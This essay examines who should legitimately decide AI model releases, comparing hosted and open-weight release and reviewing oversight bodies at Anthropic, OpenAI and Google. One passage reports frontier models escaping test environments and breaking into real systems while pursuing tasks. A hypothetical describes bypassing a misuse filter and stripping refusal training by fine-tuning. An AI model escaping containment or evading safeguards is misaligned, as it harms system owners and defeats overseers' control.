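# Procedures that could give AI release decisions legitimacy beyond the releasing company

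## What is decided when a company releases an AI model, and who is bound by it?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers set during training, rather than from rules written by programmers as in ordinary software. These numbers, called weights, contain what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open release, defines them as the parameters that fix how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and with some skill can also retrain it to behave differently. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

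A company releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. In releasing it, the company decides who may use the model, for what purposes, and with which safeguards, and whether the weights leave its own computers. The last choice matters most here because it determines whether anyone can later reverse the decision.

Releasing a model affects far more people than those who use it. Someone who loses their savings to a scam written with a model's help never agreed to any terms of service. Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, surveyed release practice in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) and found that the organisations building the systems largely determined how they were released. Solaiman added that the people most affected rarely work in those organisations.

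### From internal use to open weights

Solaiman arranged the options for releasing a model along a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. The closer a release is to fully open, the less the company can undo it.

In the most closed form of release, only the company's staff use the model, and the company can stop whenever it likes. The model can still affect people outside the company. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers escaped internal test environments during the summer of 2026, and that some broke into real systems while pursuing a task.

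A company can next admit trusted partners. If they use the model over a network, the company keeps the weights and can end their access. If it gives them the weights, it has to trust them not to share the files. Solaiman calls restricting access in this way unreliable as a technical barrier, because researchers share files within their own circles. In 2022, Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

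With hosted access, the model stays on the company's computers, and people use it through a website or an interface that lets other programs send it requests. The company can log what users do, limit their use, block some requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. It cannot take back answers that people have already copied or what they learned from them. Outsiders can also learn about the model itself by questioning it. For example, the research collective EleutherAI worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models using only the paid interface.

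With an open-weight release, the company publishes the model's weights for download. People often loosely call such models "open source", although most developers withhold the training data and training code. Once the weights are downloaded, the company no longer controls them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes these models by their broader access, greater room for customisation, the ability to run and adapt them locally, and the developer's inability to rescind access or monitor use. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) notes that there is no "undo" function. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical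 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

### One model, first hosted and then published

Suppose a company has a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. The company first offers it as a hosted service, with a filter that blocks requests for working attack code. Two months later, someone finds a phrasing that gets past the filter and uses the resulting code to attack the booking system of a chain of clinics.

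The company can close that gap for every user the same afternoon. It can shut the attacker's account, search its logs for others who tried the same phrasing, or take the model offline. But none of these steps removes the attack code from wherever the attacker put it, and a customer who has saved many of the model's answers can still use them to train a smaller imitation, a technique called distillation.

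Now suppose the company publishes the weights of the same model. The filter ran on the company's servers, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. The company may also have trained the model to refuse such requests, but further training can undo this training. When the next clinic suffers an attack, the company has no account to close and no logs to search. If it releases a corrected version, attackers have good reason to keep using the old one.

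| Who | While the company hosts the model | After the company publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Accept the company's prices, rules and monitoring; can lose access overnight | Keep a version that nobody can alter or withdraw; can strip out its safeguards; need hardware or a host |
| Non-users, such as the clinics' patients | Bear the harm, though the company can cut an attacker off if it notices | Depend on the clinics' own defences, which the same model may help to improve |
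| People abroad | Get the service only if the company, and its home government, allow it | Can download it anywhere; their own government cannot have the copies recalled |
| Later generations | Inherit whatever effects have already spread, and a choice that is still open | Inherit the effects and the copies; can restrict use but cannot unpublish |

It is hardest to judge whether a release binds later generations. A permanent copy of a model does not necessarily do permanent harm, because newer models surpass it and defenders adapt to it. A release would bind people born in 2060 if its effects lasted, for example if it put the recipe for a weapon into general circulation. Hosted access can also do this if one user gets the recipe out before the company notices. So "irreversible release" covers any release whose main effects no later decision can undo, because copies or knowledge have spread.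 Releasing open weights is the clearest example.

### From GPT-2 to models for selected partners

Companies have tried to slow the process down. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI withheld the full version, citing fear of malicious use, and published a much smaller one. In May it published a larger version and shared the two biggest with partners in AI research and security. This staged release was meant to give people time to study each version before the next came out. For the May version, OpenAI considered, among other things, how easily people could produce coherent text with it, how soon others would build an equivalent, and what misuse had already come to light. It called the policy an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right.

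OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2 nine months after the announcement. By then, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could retrain the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. But OpenAI had found no strong evidence of actual misuse, and in a survey by its partners at Cornell University, the largest version's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the next largest version's 6.72. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead with the release.

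Withholding the model had lost much of its effect in any case. OpenAI had kept back the weights, the dataset and the training code, but it had published a technical paper, and knowledge of a method is harder to withhold than files. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, replicated it in August.

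GPT-2 was released in stages that led towards publication, an endpoint that the practice of 2026 lacks. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, but did not offer it generally, a decision that InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) describes as unusual. The model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names the launch partners that received it for defensive work, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 further organisations that maintain critical software. The company later invited about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

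By November the arrangement had two tiers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products that are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that apply and pass vetting. Because Anthropic hosts both, it can change the boundary between them at any time. Hosting also allowed it to take an earlier pair offline when the US government ordered it to, and to restore them afterwards.

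Releasing a dangerous tool to defenders first is more careful than selling it to everyone at once, and giving them a head start is a sensible aim. But Anthropic chose which defenders got early access. A water company that was not on the list, or a country with no organisation on it, had to accept the order in which others repaired their software.

### Withholding is a company's choice too

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had signed the GPT-2 announcement seven years earlier, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which screen for dangerous uses of a model. The company had found the classifiers below the standard it thought more capable models require. It had also held back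 full internal deployment of one frontier model while it did further testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The essay also describes a separate decision, which some coverage confused with the pause on release. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The pause on release had a condition attached but no date. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that existing models stayed available. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

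Anthropic wrote the standard for release, measured its classifiers against it and found that they fell short, and it would also judge when they were good enough. Someone who fears misuse may welcome the result, and the company gave up revenue to get it, but one company made the decision, just as it would have for a launch. People who could have used a better model for medical research or for securing their systems had to wait, and nobody had asked them. In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping AI development altogether both infeasible and undesirable. Readers have little say in how Anthropic acts on that view, whether they would rather stop development or speed it up. Amodei seems aware of the problem. He writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and he proposes legislation that would require it in some cases.

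A pause differs from a publication in that it can be reversed, by Anthropic's current leaders next week or by whoever runs the company next year.

### Is publishing the weights itself democratic?

If the problem is that one company holds the decision, publishing the weights is a direct remedy because then nobody holds it. Many people in AI research support open release on this principle. They object to the power of a few rich companies, mostly in Western countries, that build systems the whole world uses and export their own values and ideas of acceptable use with them. Open weights let outsiders inspect the model, adapt it to their own language or purposes, and check the company's claims. DeepSeek's publication of its R1 model allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. A local copy also gives its owner security of access. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues,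 2025) points out that such a copy stays the same version and depends on no outside party. That could matter to customers like Anthropic's, who lost access to two models because of a government order.

Who gains power from the release of an open model depends partly on money. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors needed to run DeepSeek v3 locally cost at least $256,000 at early 2025 prices, excluding servers. Smaller distilled versions of its sister model R1 run on a single processor, in some cases on a personal computer, and people without the hardware can rent computing power. Even so, the first to benefit from a large open model are firms, universities, governments and skilled enthusiasts.

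The word "democratic" raises a more basic difficulty. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes sharing AI itself from sharing its governance, meaning influence over how people use, develop and distribute it. Publishing a model's weights does a great deal to share the AI, but it gives the clinic's patients no voice in whether the model should have been released, which the company decided alone. Companies have usually kept control of what comes next, too. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that companies had released models but had not by then transferred any to a vendor-neutral foundation for open governance, as they sometimes do with software.

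Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, whereas a company that keeps them closed can still publish them later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject. Voters in a democracy can ordinarily undo what their predecessors did. If a large majority in 2028 wanted a model published in 2026 out of circulation, they could punish its use and fund defences, but they could not restore the earlier situation. They might well know far more about the danger than the people who published it. Seger and colleagues recommend holding some highly capable models back "at least initially", because safeguards and society's resilience may improve.

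Defenders of openness reply that keeping a model closed preserves a choice for the company, but not one the public can exercise. They add that delay can also have permanent effects, since a firm that alone holds a powerful tool for three years may gain a position that no later government can easily dislodge. That seems right, so irreversibility counts against both publishing a model and keeping it closed. It counts more heavily against publishing where the model could help someone cause mass harm, because governments have at least used the law to break up monopolies before.

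Much then depends on how much a release adds to what people can already get. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025, the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. Other open-weight models performed comparably. One can read the result as a warning that near-frontier ability in a dangerous field was about to become permanently available, or as evidence that it already was and that one more copy would change little.

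*Beyond the Binary* proposes to resolve the dispute over how open a release should be by using tiers, in which a developer opens a model further as evidence of its safety accumulates. This would keep the choice open for longer, but someone would have to decide when the evidence is sufficient. If the company decides that itself, it is in the same position as Anthropic in November, when Anthropic assessed its own classifiers.

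## What makes a decision legitimate for people who did not take it?

In November, Anthropic judged its own classifiers inadequate, and it may well have been right. Someone who has never dealt with the company could still ask why its judgement should settle the matter for anyone else. That is a question about legitimacy. A decision is legitimate when the people it binds have good reason to accept it, even if they disagree with it.

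*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006), an essay on bodies such as the World Trade Organization, distinguishes two senses of "legitimacy". In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe it has that right. An institution can have either without the other, so "perceived legitimacy" is a clearer name for the belief.

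The United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq, while under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and the UN bodies in charge did not follow the UN's own accountability procedures. An inquiry raised doubts about those bodies in 2005, but they were already at fault before anyone doubted them. The reverse happened with Covid-19 vaccines. The US Food and Drug Administration had a committee of outside experts consider the first ones in a meeting that anyone could watch, yet many people still thought the approval improper. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle* (2024), connect such widespread vaccine scepticism with a wider distrust of institutions.

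An institution that depends on cooperation can do little unless people see it as legitimate. But a company can increase perceived legitimacy by appointing a few well-known people to a board, so public trust in a procedure is weak evidence that the procedure deserves it.

Legitimacy also requires less than justice does. If people supported only the institutions that matched their own moral views, they would support almost none. A club member has reason to follow a rule they think silly, because they agreed to the rules when they joined. Buchanan and Keohane call such a reason content-independent, meaning that it holds whether or not the particular rule is good. For an AI release, people who wanted the model kept private would need such a reason to accept its publication, and people who wanted it published would need one to accept a refusal. A fair election gives the losers a reason of this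 kind, but a company's assurance that it thought hard does not. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) raises this objection to the document in which Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should reason and behave, which the paper describes as serious and admirably transparent but not authorised by any public.

### Standards from trade bodies, the European Union and health insurers

Buchanan and Keohane propose three substantive conditions for the legitimacy of international institutions, which have no world electorate to authorise them. Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution does not persist in serious injustice, especially violations of the least controversial human rights. Comparative benefit means that it provides something people could not otherwise get. Its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching would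 not be too burdensome. Institutional integrity means that its conduct broadly matches its own stated procedures and goals, a condition the UN's Oil-for-Food programme failed. An institution's claim is stronger the more of these conditions it meets and the more fully it meets them. One that falls short on some condition may still be legitimate if it protects something important and the alternatives are grim.

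They also think the institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. They do not think this consent is enough, because democratic governments answer to their own citizens and tend to disregard foreigners' interests.

Outsiders can rarely check the three conditions themselves, so Buchanan and Keohane presume an institution illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders would need to judge it. A buyer similarly suspects a used car that the seller will not let a mechanic examine. The same inference applies to a developer that keeps evaluators away from its model, though a developer may have an honest reason that most car sellers lack, such as protecting the weights from theft.

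Buchanan and Keohane define accountability as requiring standards, information and the ability to impose costs on those who fall short. The World Bank has traditionally been very accountable to its biggest donor countries, but this did not ensure that the people living with its rules had a meaningful part in making them. A company's directors are similarly accountable to shareholders. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want the terms of accountability to be open to challenge, including who may hold the institution to account.

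Scholars of the European Union distinguish three kinds of legitimacy. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), adds "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process between participation and results. It depends on how effective, accountable, transparent and inclusive that process is, and how open it is to interest groups that want to be heard.

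By these measures, OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had tolerable output and respectable throughput, but hardly any input from the public. Schmidt (2019) argues in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* that good process is necessary but cannot replace input or output. On this view, a company that publishes longer safety documents improves its throughput but does not make up for a lack of public input.

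Health insurers are the closest match to an AI company, because they can be private firms that decide which treatments to fund for patients who had no part in the decision. Norman Daniels and James Sabin addressed that problem in 1997 with a framework called accountability for reasonableness. *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* (2024) traces its history. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, Daniels and Sabin assume that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on the principles for rationing care.

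*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, sets out their four conditions. Relevance requires decisions to rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on the matter. Publicity requires that anyone can find out the decisions and the reasons for them. Appeals lets people challenge a decision and lets those in charge revise it in response. Enforcement requires voluntary or public regulation to ensure that the other three conditions are met.

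These conditions can be harder to meet than they look. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* applied them to Ontario's strategy for reducing waiting times. The strategy's expert panels tried to base their decisions on scientific evidence and other justifiable factors, and many interested groups took part, but the public did not. Nobody could tell whether the public would have chosen the same reasons or weighed them the same way, so the strategy only partly met the relevance condition. A release board made up only of security researchers would be open to the same criticism.

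AI releases break the appeals condition more easily than the others. An insurer that wrongly refuses to fund a drug can reverse the refusal for the next patient, and often for the same one, but a company that has published a model's weights cannot take them back. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) asks for "a credible second look" at decisions, through accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress. For open weights, that second look has to come before publication.

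### Affected by a decision, or subject to it

These accounts do not specify whose acceptance counts. Fung and Gray trace one answer to the Roman law code of Justinian: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." Under the modern form of this all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it.

In 2007, the political philosopher Robert Goodin identified a logical difficulty with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Who is affected depends on what is decided. Patients at a clinic on another continent may lose their appointments if a company publishes its model's weights and someone uses them to attack the clinic, but they would notice nothing if the company kept the model private. Nobody can list the people affected until the outcome is known, yet those people are supposed to vote on that outcome.

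To escape the circle, Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, would include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. That would give nearly everyone alive a say on nearly every subject, and it would include people not yet born, for whom somebody else would have to act. Goodin accepts this as an ideal, but a single world electorate may be politically impossible and, because people feel so little for distant strangers, perhaps even undesirable for now.

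The rival all-subjected principle gives a say only to those who must obey the rule. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, so even this principle would give many outsiders a vote. Applied to a model release, it would oddly give a say to the company's customers, who must obey its terms of service, but not to the clinic's patients, who don't have to obey any rule the company sets.

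That result seems wrong. As Goodin says, a binding law both applies to people and materially changes their options. A release does not require outsiders to do anything, but it changes their options and they cannot decline it. This gives them a claim to some influence, though not necessarily a vote. Fung and Gray mention weaker forms, such as the right to speak in a public forum or a legal duty on decision-makers to examine how their choices affect others.

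Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), replies that these weaker forms are not democratic, since a benevolent monarch could grant them and keep all the power. But Stilz also shows how a vote can fail the people who need it most. Suppose factories in Peru pollute the air in Bolivia. In a joint ballot, 30 million Peruvians who want to keep the jobs can outvote 10 million Bolivians who want clean air. An international commission that let Bolivians contest its rulings might treat them more fairly. The users of a popular AI model will usually outnumber the people it harms, so they could outvote those people in a world ballot on its release.

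### Is a lawful release anyone else's business?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades the legitimacy of AI governance arrangements. Its lowest grade, "failing", applies where private actors exercise something like governmental authority without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. A company can fairly answer that it does not govern anyone, since it built a product with its own money and the law allows it to distribute that product.

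Stilz makes the philosophical case for such an answer, beginning with an example from Robert Nozick. Four men propose marriage to a woman. Her choice will shape all of their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. The same can hold for organisations. Harvard's decision to reject 35,315 applicants in 2016 mattered a great deal to them, but they had no claim to a say in its admissions policy. If they had a vote, they would outnumber the students and staff, and would probably vote to admit themselves. Within the limits of justice, a right to decide includes a right to affect other people. Goodin agrees that there is a private sphere in which majorities should not interfere, but does not settle whether it covers associations as well as individuals.

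Applied to AI, the objection is also democratic, because an ethics board with no statute behind it may let unelected people block releases that legislators have chosen not to restrict. If voters want restrictions, their representatives can pass a law, which would have more authority than any ethics board.

For most releases the objection seems right. A company that brings out a slightly better translation model does not need anyone's permission.

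A release that could gravely harm people outside the transaction is different. Nozick's suitors and Harvard's applicants were refused something they had no right to, whereas a patient whose clinic goes offline in an attack loses something they already had. Stilz defends organisations' right to decide for themselves within duties of justice, but wants outside constraints on decision-makers who could significantly harm others.

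The law usually enforces that limit after harm has occurred. A manufacturer whose boilers explode pays the people they injure, and the prospect of paying makes it careful. This works badly if the victims are dead, the damage exceeds everything the company owns, or nobody can trace the harm to its source. The last is likely once attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines. When payment afterwards cannot deter or repair the harm, somebody has to check for danger beforehand.

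Legitimacy matters even when the act is lawful. Fung and Gray cite Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, and the state's libertarian government does not object. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms, but their citizens cannot vote in Texas. One legislature's permission or silence gives people harmed in other countries little reason to accept the result. The same applies to releasing model weights that anyone in the world can download.

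The objection still has some force even here. Withholding a model can also harm outsiders without compensation, such as a patient whose treatment arrives a year late, and predictions of grave harm are often wrong, as they were for GPT-2. The argument therefore supports outside checks only on releases that could credibly cause grave harm that nobody can compensate, and the checkers must be able to approve a release quickly as well as refuse it. If the company alone decides which releases fall into that class, it can avoid the check by calling its model harmless, so outsiders also need a way to challenge that classification.

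### The six questions

These arguments lead to six questions about any body that claims to oversee a release.

| Question | Where it comes from | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Power: can the body delay or stop the release? | Daniels and Sabin's enforcement condition; Buchanan and Keohane's requirement that accountability include sanctions | The company notes the body's objection and launches |
| Independence: who appoints, pays and dismisses it? | The World Bank's accountability to its donors | The chief executive renews the members' contracts every year |
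| Knowledge: does it see what the company sees, in time? | The used car that no mechanic may examine | It receives a summary the day before the launch |
| Public reasons: are its reasons public? | The publicity condition | A press release announces that the review is complete |
| Reach: does it hear those who will be bound? | The all-affected principle; the relevance condition, which Ontario only partly met | It invites the company's customers |
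| Room for correction: can anyone correct an error before the point of no return? | The appeals condition; the irreversibility of open weights | Approval and publication happen on the same day |

If a company may ignore a body's findings, that body is advisory and has no binding power over the decision, although a well-timed public objection may still embarrass the company or prompt a regulator to act. Even a veto over release has limits. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes control over frontier AI as a chain running from the model through computing power and applications to deployment, with no organisation holding all of it.

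Publishing the reasons for a decision can conflict with safety, since a board should not publish working attack code to explain why it refused a release. Buchanan and Keohane favour a very strong presumption of openness that good reasons can rebut. A board could disclose that the model wrote successful attacks on hospital software but withhold the code.

The six questions do not cover whether the release will turn out well, so a body could do well on all of them and still approve a disastrous release. Results matter to legitimacy, as the literature on the European Union recognises, but nobody knows them on the day of the decision.

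A further test is whether any finding could have changed the outcome. If none could, the reviewing body exists for show. Someone should be able to name, in advance, a test result or an argument that would stop the release, delay it or change its terms. Probably nobody can if the company has already announced the date and sold access when the reviewers arrive. A public consultation fails the same test if nothing people say can change the plan.

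A long run of approvals does not show whether a review body influences release decisions, because a company that expects a hard review may fix its model before submitting it. Better evidence is whether the body wrote down its thresholds before testing began, whether the company had enough time to act on the findings, and whether the review changed any past release. An advisory body can have influence if the company has changed its plans on the body's advice, while a board with a formal veto can lack it if the board never receives the information that would lead it to use the veto.

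### A board that passes four and fails two

Suppose the company with the flaw-finding model wants to publish the model's weights and first sets up a seven-member release board. A foundation with its own endowment appoints and pays the members for single six-year terms, and the company cannot dismiss them. A contract lets the board veto any publication of weights. The members see every test result eight weeks before a proposed release, can run their own tests, and publish their reasons. But all seven are security researchers, they take evidence only from other security researchers, and when they approve a release, the weights go online the next morning.

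The board does well on power, independence, knowledge and public reasons. It also passes the test of whether a review is just for show, since a bad enough finding would stop the release. It fails on reach and on room for correction.

The failure of reach seriously weakens the decision's legitimacy but does not remove it. The board's seven specialists will probably think about clinics in general, but they are less likely to know that many small clinics run ten-year-old booking software because nobody will pay to replace it. The board can correct this by hearing from clinics before its next decision. Until it does, the clinics still have part of what they are owed, because a competent and independent body has examined the risk and explained why it thought the risk acceptable.

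The lack of room for correction matters more when a release can't be reversed. If the company were only offering hosted access, a launch the next morning would be tolerable. A clinic's technician could read the board's reasons on Thursday, notice that the board assumed every clinic installs updates within a month, and write in. The company could then restrict access on Friday. Once the weights are public, writing in achieves very little. Publishing the reasons is also a much weaker check, because nobody outside had a chance to read them while the decision was still open. This failure is enough to make the decision illegitimate for an irreversible release, however good the board is in other respects.

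One fairly easy remedy is for the board to approve publication provisionally and have the company host the model for 60 days. The board would then allow the weights to be released only if no new evidence had reopened the question. Some users would have to wait two months for the weights, and the delay would not catch an error that takes two years to surface.

Other failures would have changed the verdict. Without power, the board could only advise, and the decision would still belong to the company. A lack of knowledge is just as damaging, because members who do not know what the model can do are guessing when they use their veto. Independence is more a matter of degree. Members whom the company pays can still resist it, but their veto has no force if the chief executive can replace them between their finding and the launch. A board can keep its reasons secret once if publishing them would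 help attackers, but if it did so for years, Buchanan and Keohane's presumption of illegitimacy would apply to it as well.

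## Do boards and trusts set up to check a company change what it releases?

No frontier developer has given outsiders as much power as the imaginary release board, which had a contractual veto over publishing weights. Two have set up weaker checks. OpenAI has a committee of directors that can halt a release, and Anthropic has a trust that elects directors, who could halt one. Neither body has publicly stopped a model's release.

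### The trust behind Anthropic's board

Directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders, who usually want it to sell things. To change this, Anthropic first incorporated in Delaware as a public benefit corporation, which lets directors pursue a stated public mission and the interests of people the company affects, alongside profit. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the mission in Anthropic's certificate is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors of a public benefit corporation may put safety ahead of revenue, but no outsider can make them do it. Anthropic then created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to address this.

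The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets its trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of directors they can elect rises over time and as the company raises money. Under the 2023 plan, it was to reach a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic says the trust has five trustees, who have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise and are insulated from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors. Later appointees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

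A majority of directors could forbid a launch or dismiss the chief executive, but the trustees themselves can do neither. Anthropic described the trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leadership when it announced Cuéllar's appointment. Under Anthropic's safety policy in 2025, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They then sent their decision and the evidence to the board and the trust before going ahead, so the trustees had time to object but no vote.

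If the trustees thought the flaw-finding model too dangerous to publish and the chief executive disagreed, they would have to persuade the directors. If that failed, they would have to replace enough directors to win a vote, and the new directors would have to act before the weights went online. If this power affects releases at all, it is probably because an executive who expects to lose such a dispute may give way early. It is also awkward to use. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

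Anthropic's 2023 design also included "failsafe" provisions, under which a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This is a sensible safeguard, because nobody outside elects the five trustees and they could otherwise make serious mistakes while answering to no one. But it makes their independence depend on who owns the shares. Anthropic announced in 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, which gave it the option of going public once regulators had finished their review. People who buy shares on the stock market may care less about the mission than the early investors did. *The Filing*, an essay by thesythesis.ai prompted by the draft, reports that the trust can also request external review of the company's risk reports. Such a review would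 give the trustees better information but no new power to block the company's decisions.

There is no public record of the trust blocking or delaying a release. The obvious candidate is the November 2026 pause on general release, which Amodei presented as the company's own decision.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, which made it a poor check on him. The company reorganized the committee that September after a 90-day review. The Decoder lists four members: Zico Kolter, the chair, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Senior managers were to brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The committee, together with the full board,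 could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their concerns.

The committee's current powers come from an agreement with California and Delaware. In 2025 OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit, wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The two states' attorneys general, who supervise charities, could have contested the plan in court, but they agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions.

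Several of these concern the committee, which stays with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and did not move to the new corporation. According to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, a reprint of Delaware's statement, the committee can require safety measures up to and including a halt, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". So OpenAI cannot overcome an objection by showing that the model passed the company's own tests. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the corporation's, though SecurityWeek reports that he can observe all the corporation's board meetings and see the information it gets about AI safety decisions.

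At OpenAI, there is little separation between the foundation's board and the corporation's board, which it oversees. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not also sit on the corporation's board. All the others may sit on both, in which case they oversee themselves. But OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance.

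Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics of OpenAI's restructuring, called the outcome still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). The concession the coalition valued most binds the corporation's directors. When they decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests (Not For Private Gain, 2026). Anthropic's corporate form has directors pursue both the mission and shareholders' financial interests.

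OpenAI's committee has more direct formal power over a release than any other body in this section. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's concerns ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. But he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

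In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss for further safety tests, saying that weights cannot be pulled back once they are out. A good committee would ask for this kind of delay. OpenAI's committee may have done so, or the engineers may have wanted another few weeks and the committee heard about it afterwards. People outside OpenAI cannot tell which happened, so they cannot give the committee credit for the delay.

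### Google's council of 2019

On 26 March 2019, Google announced a weaker check, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Google picked its eight outside members, who were to meet four times that year and advise on hard questions such as facial recognition. The council had no power to stop anything, and it ended almost at once.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from the council because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew, saying it was not the right forum for him. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had held a meeting.

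This seems to show that a council is vulnerable when the company alone chooses its members, though some people take it as proof that such councils are impossible in a polarised country. Google had decided who would speak for society, so everyone who disliked a choice had a complaint against Google, and the company could end the complaints by ending the council. If a legislature had fixed the seats and the method of filling them, the quarrel might have been just as bitter, but Google could not have quickly ended it on its own.

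### A promise at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document about frontier models. (Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI (which belongs to SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia.

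Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
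- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that problems get fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

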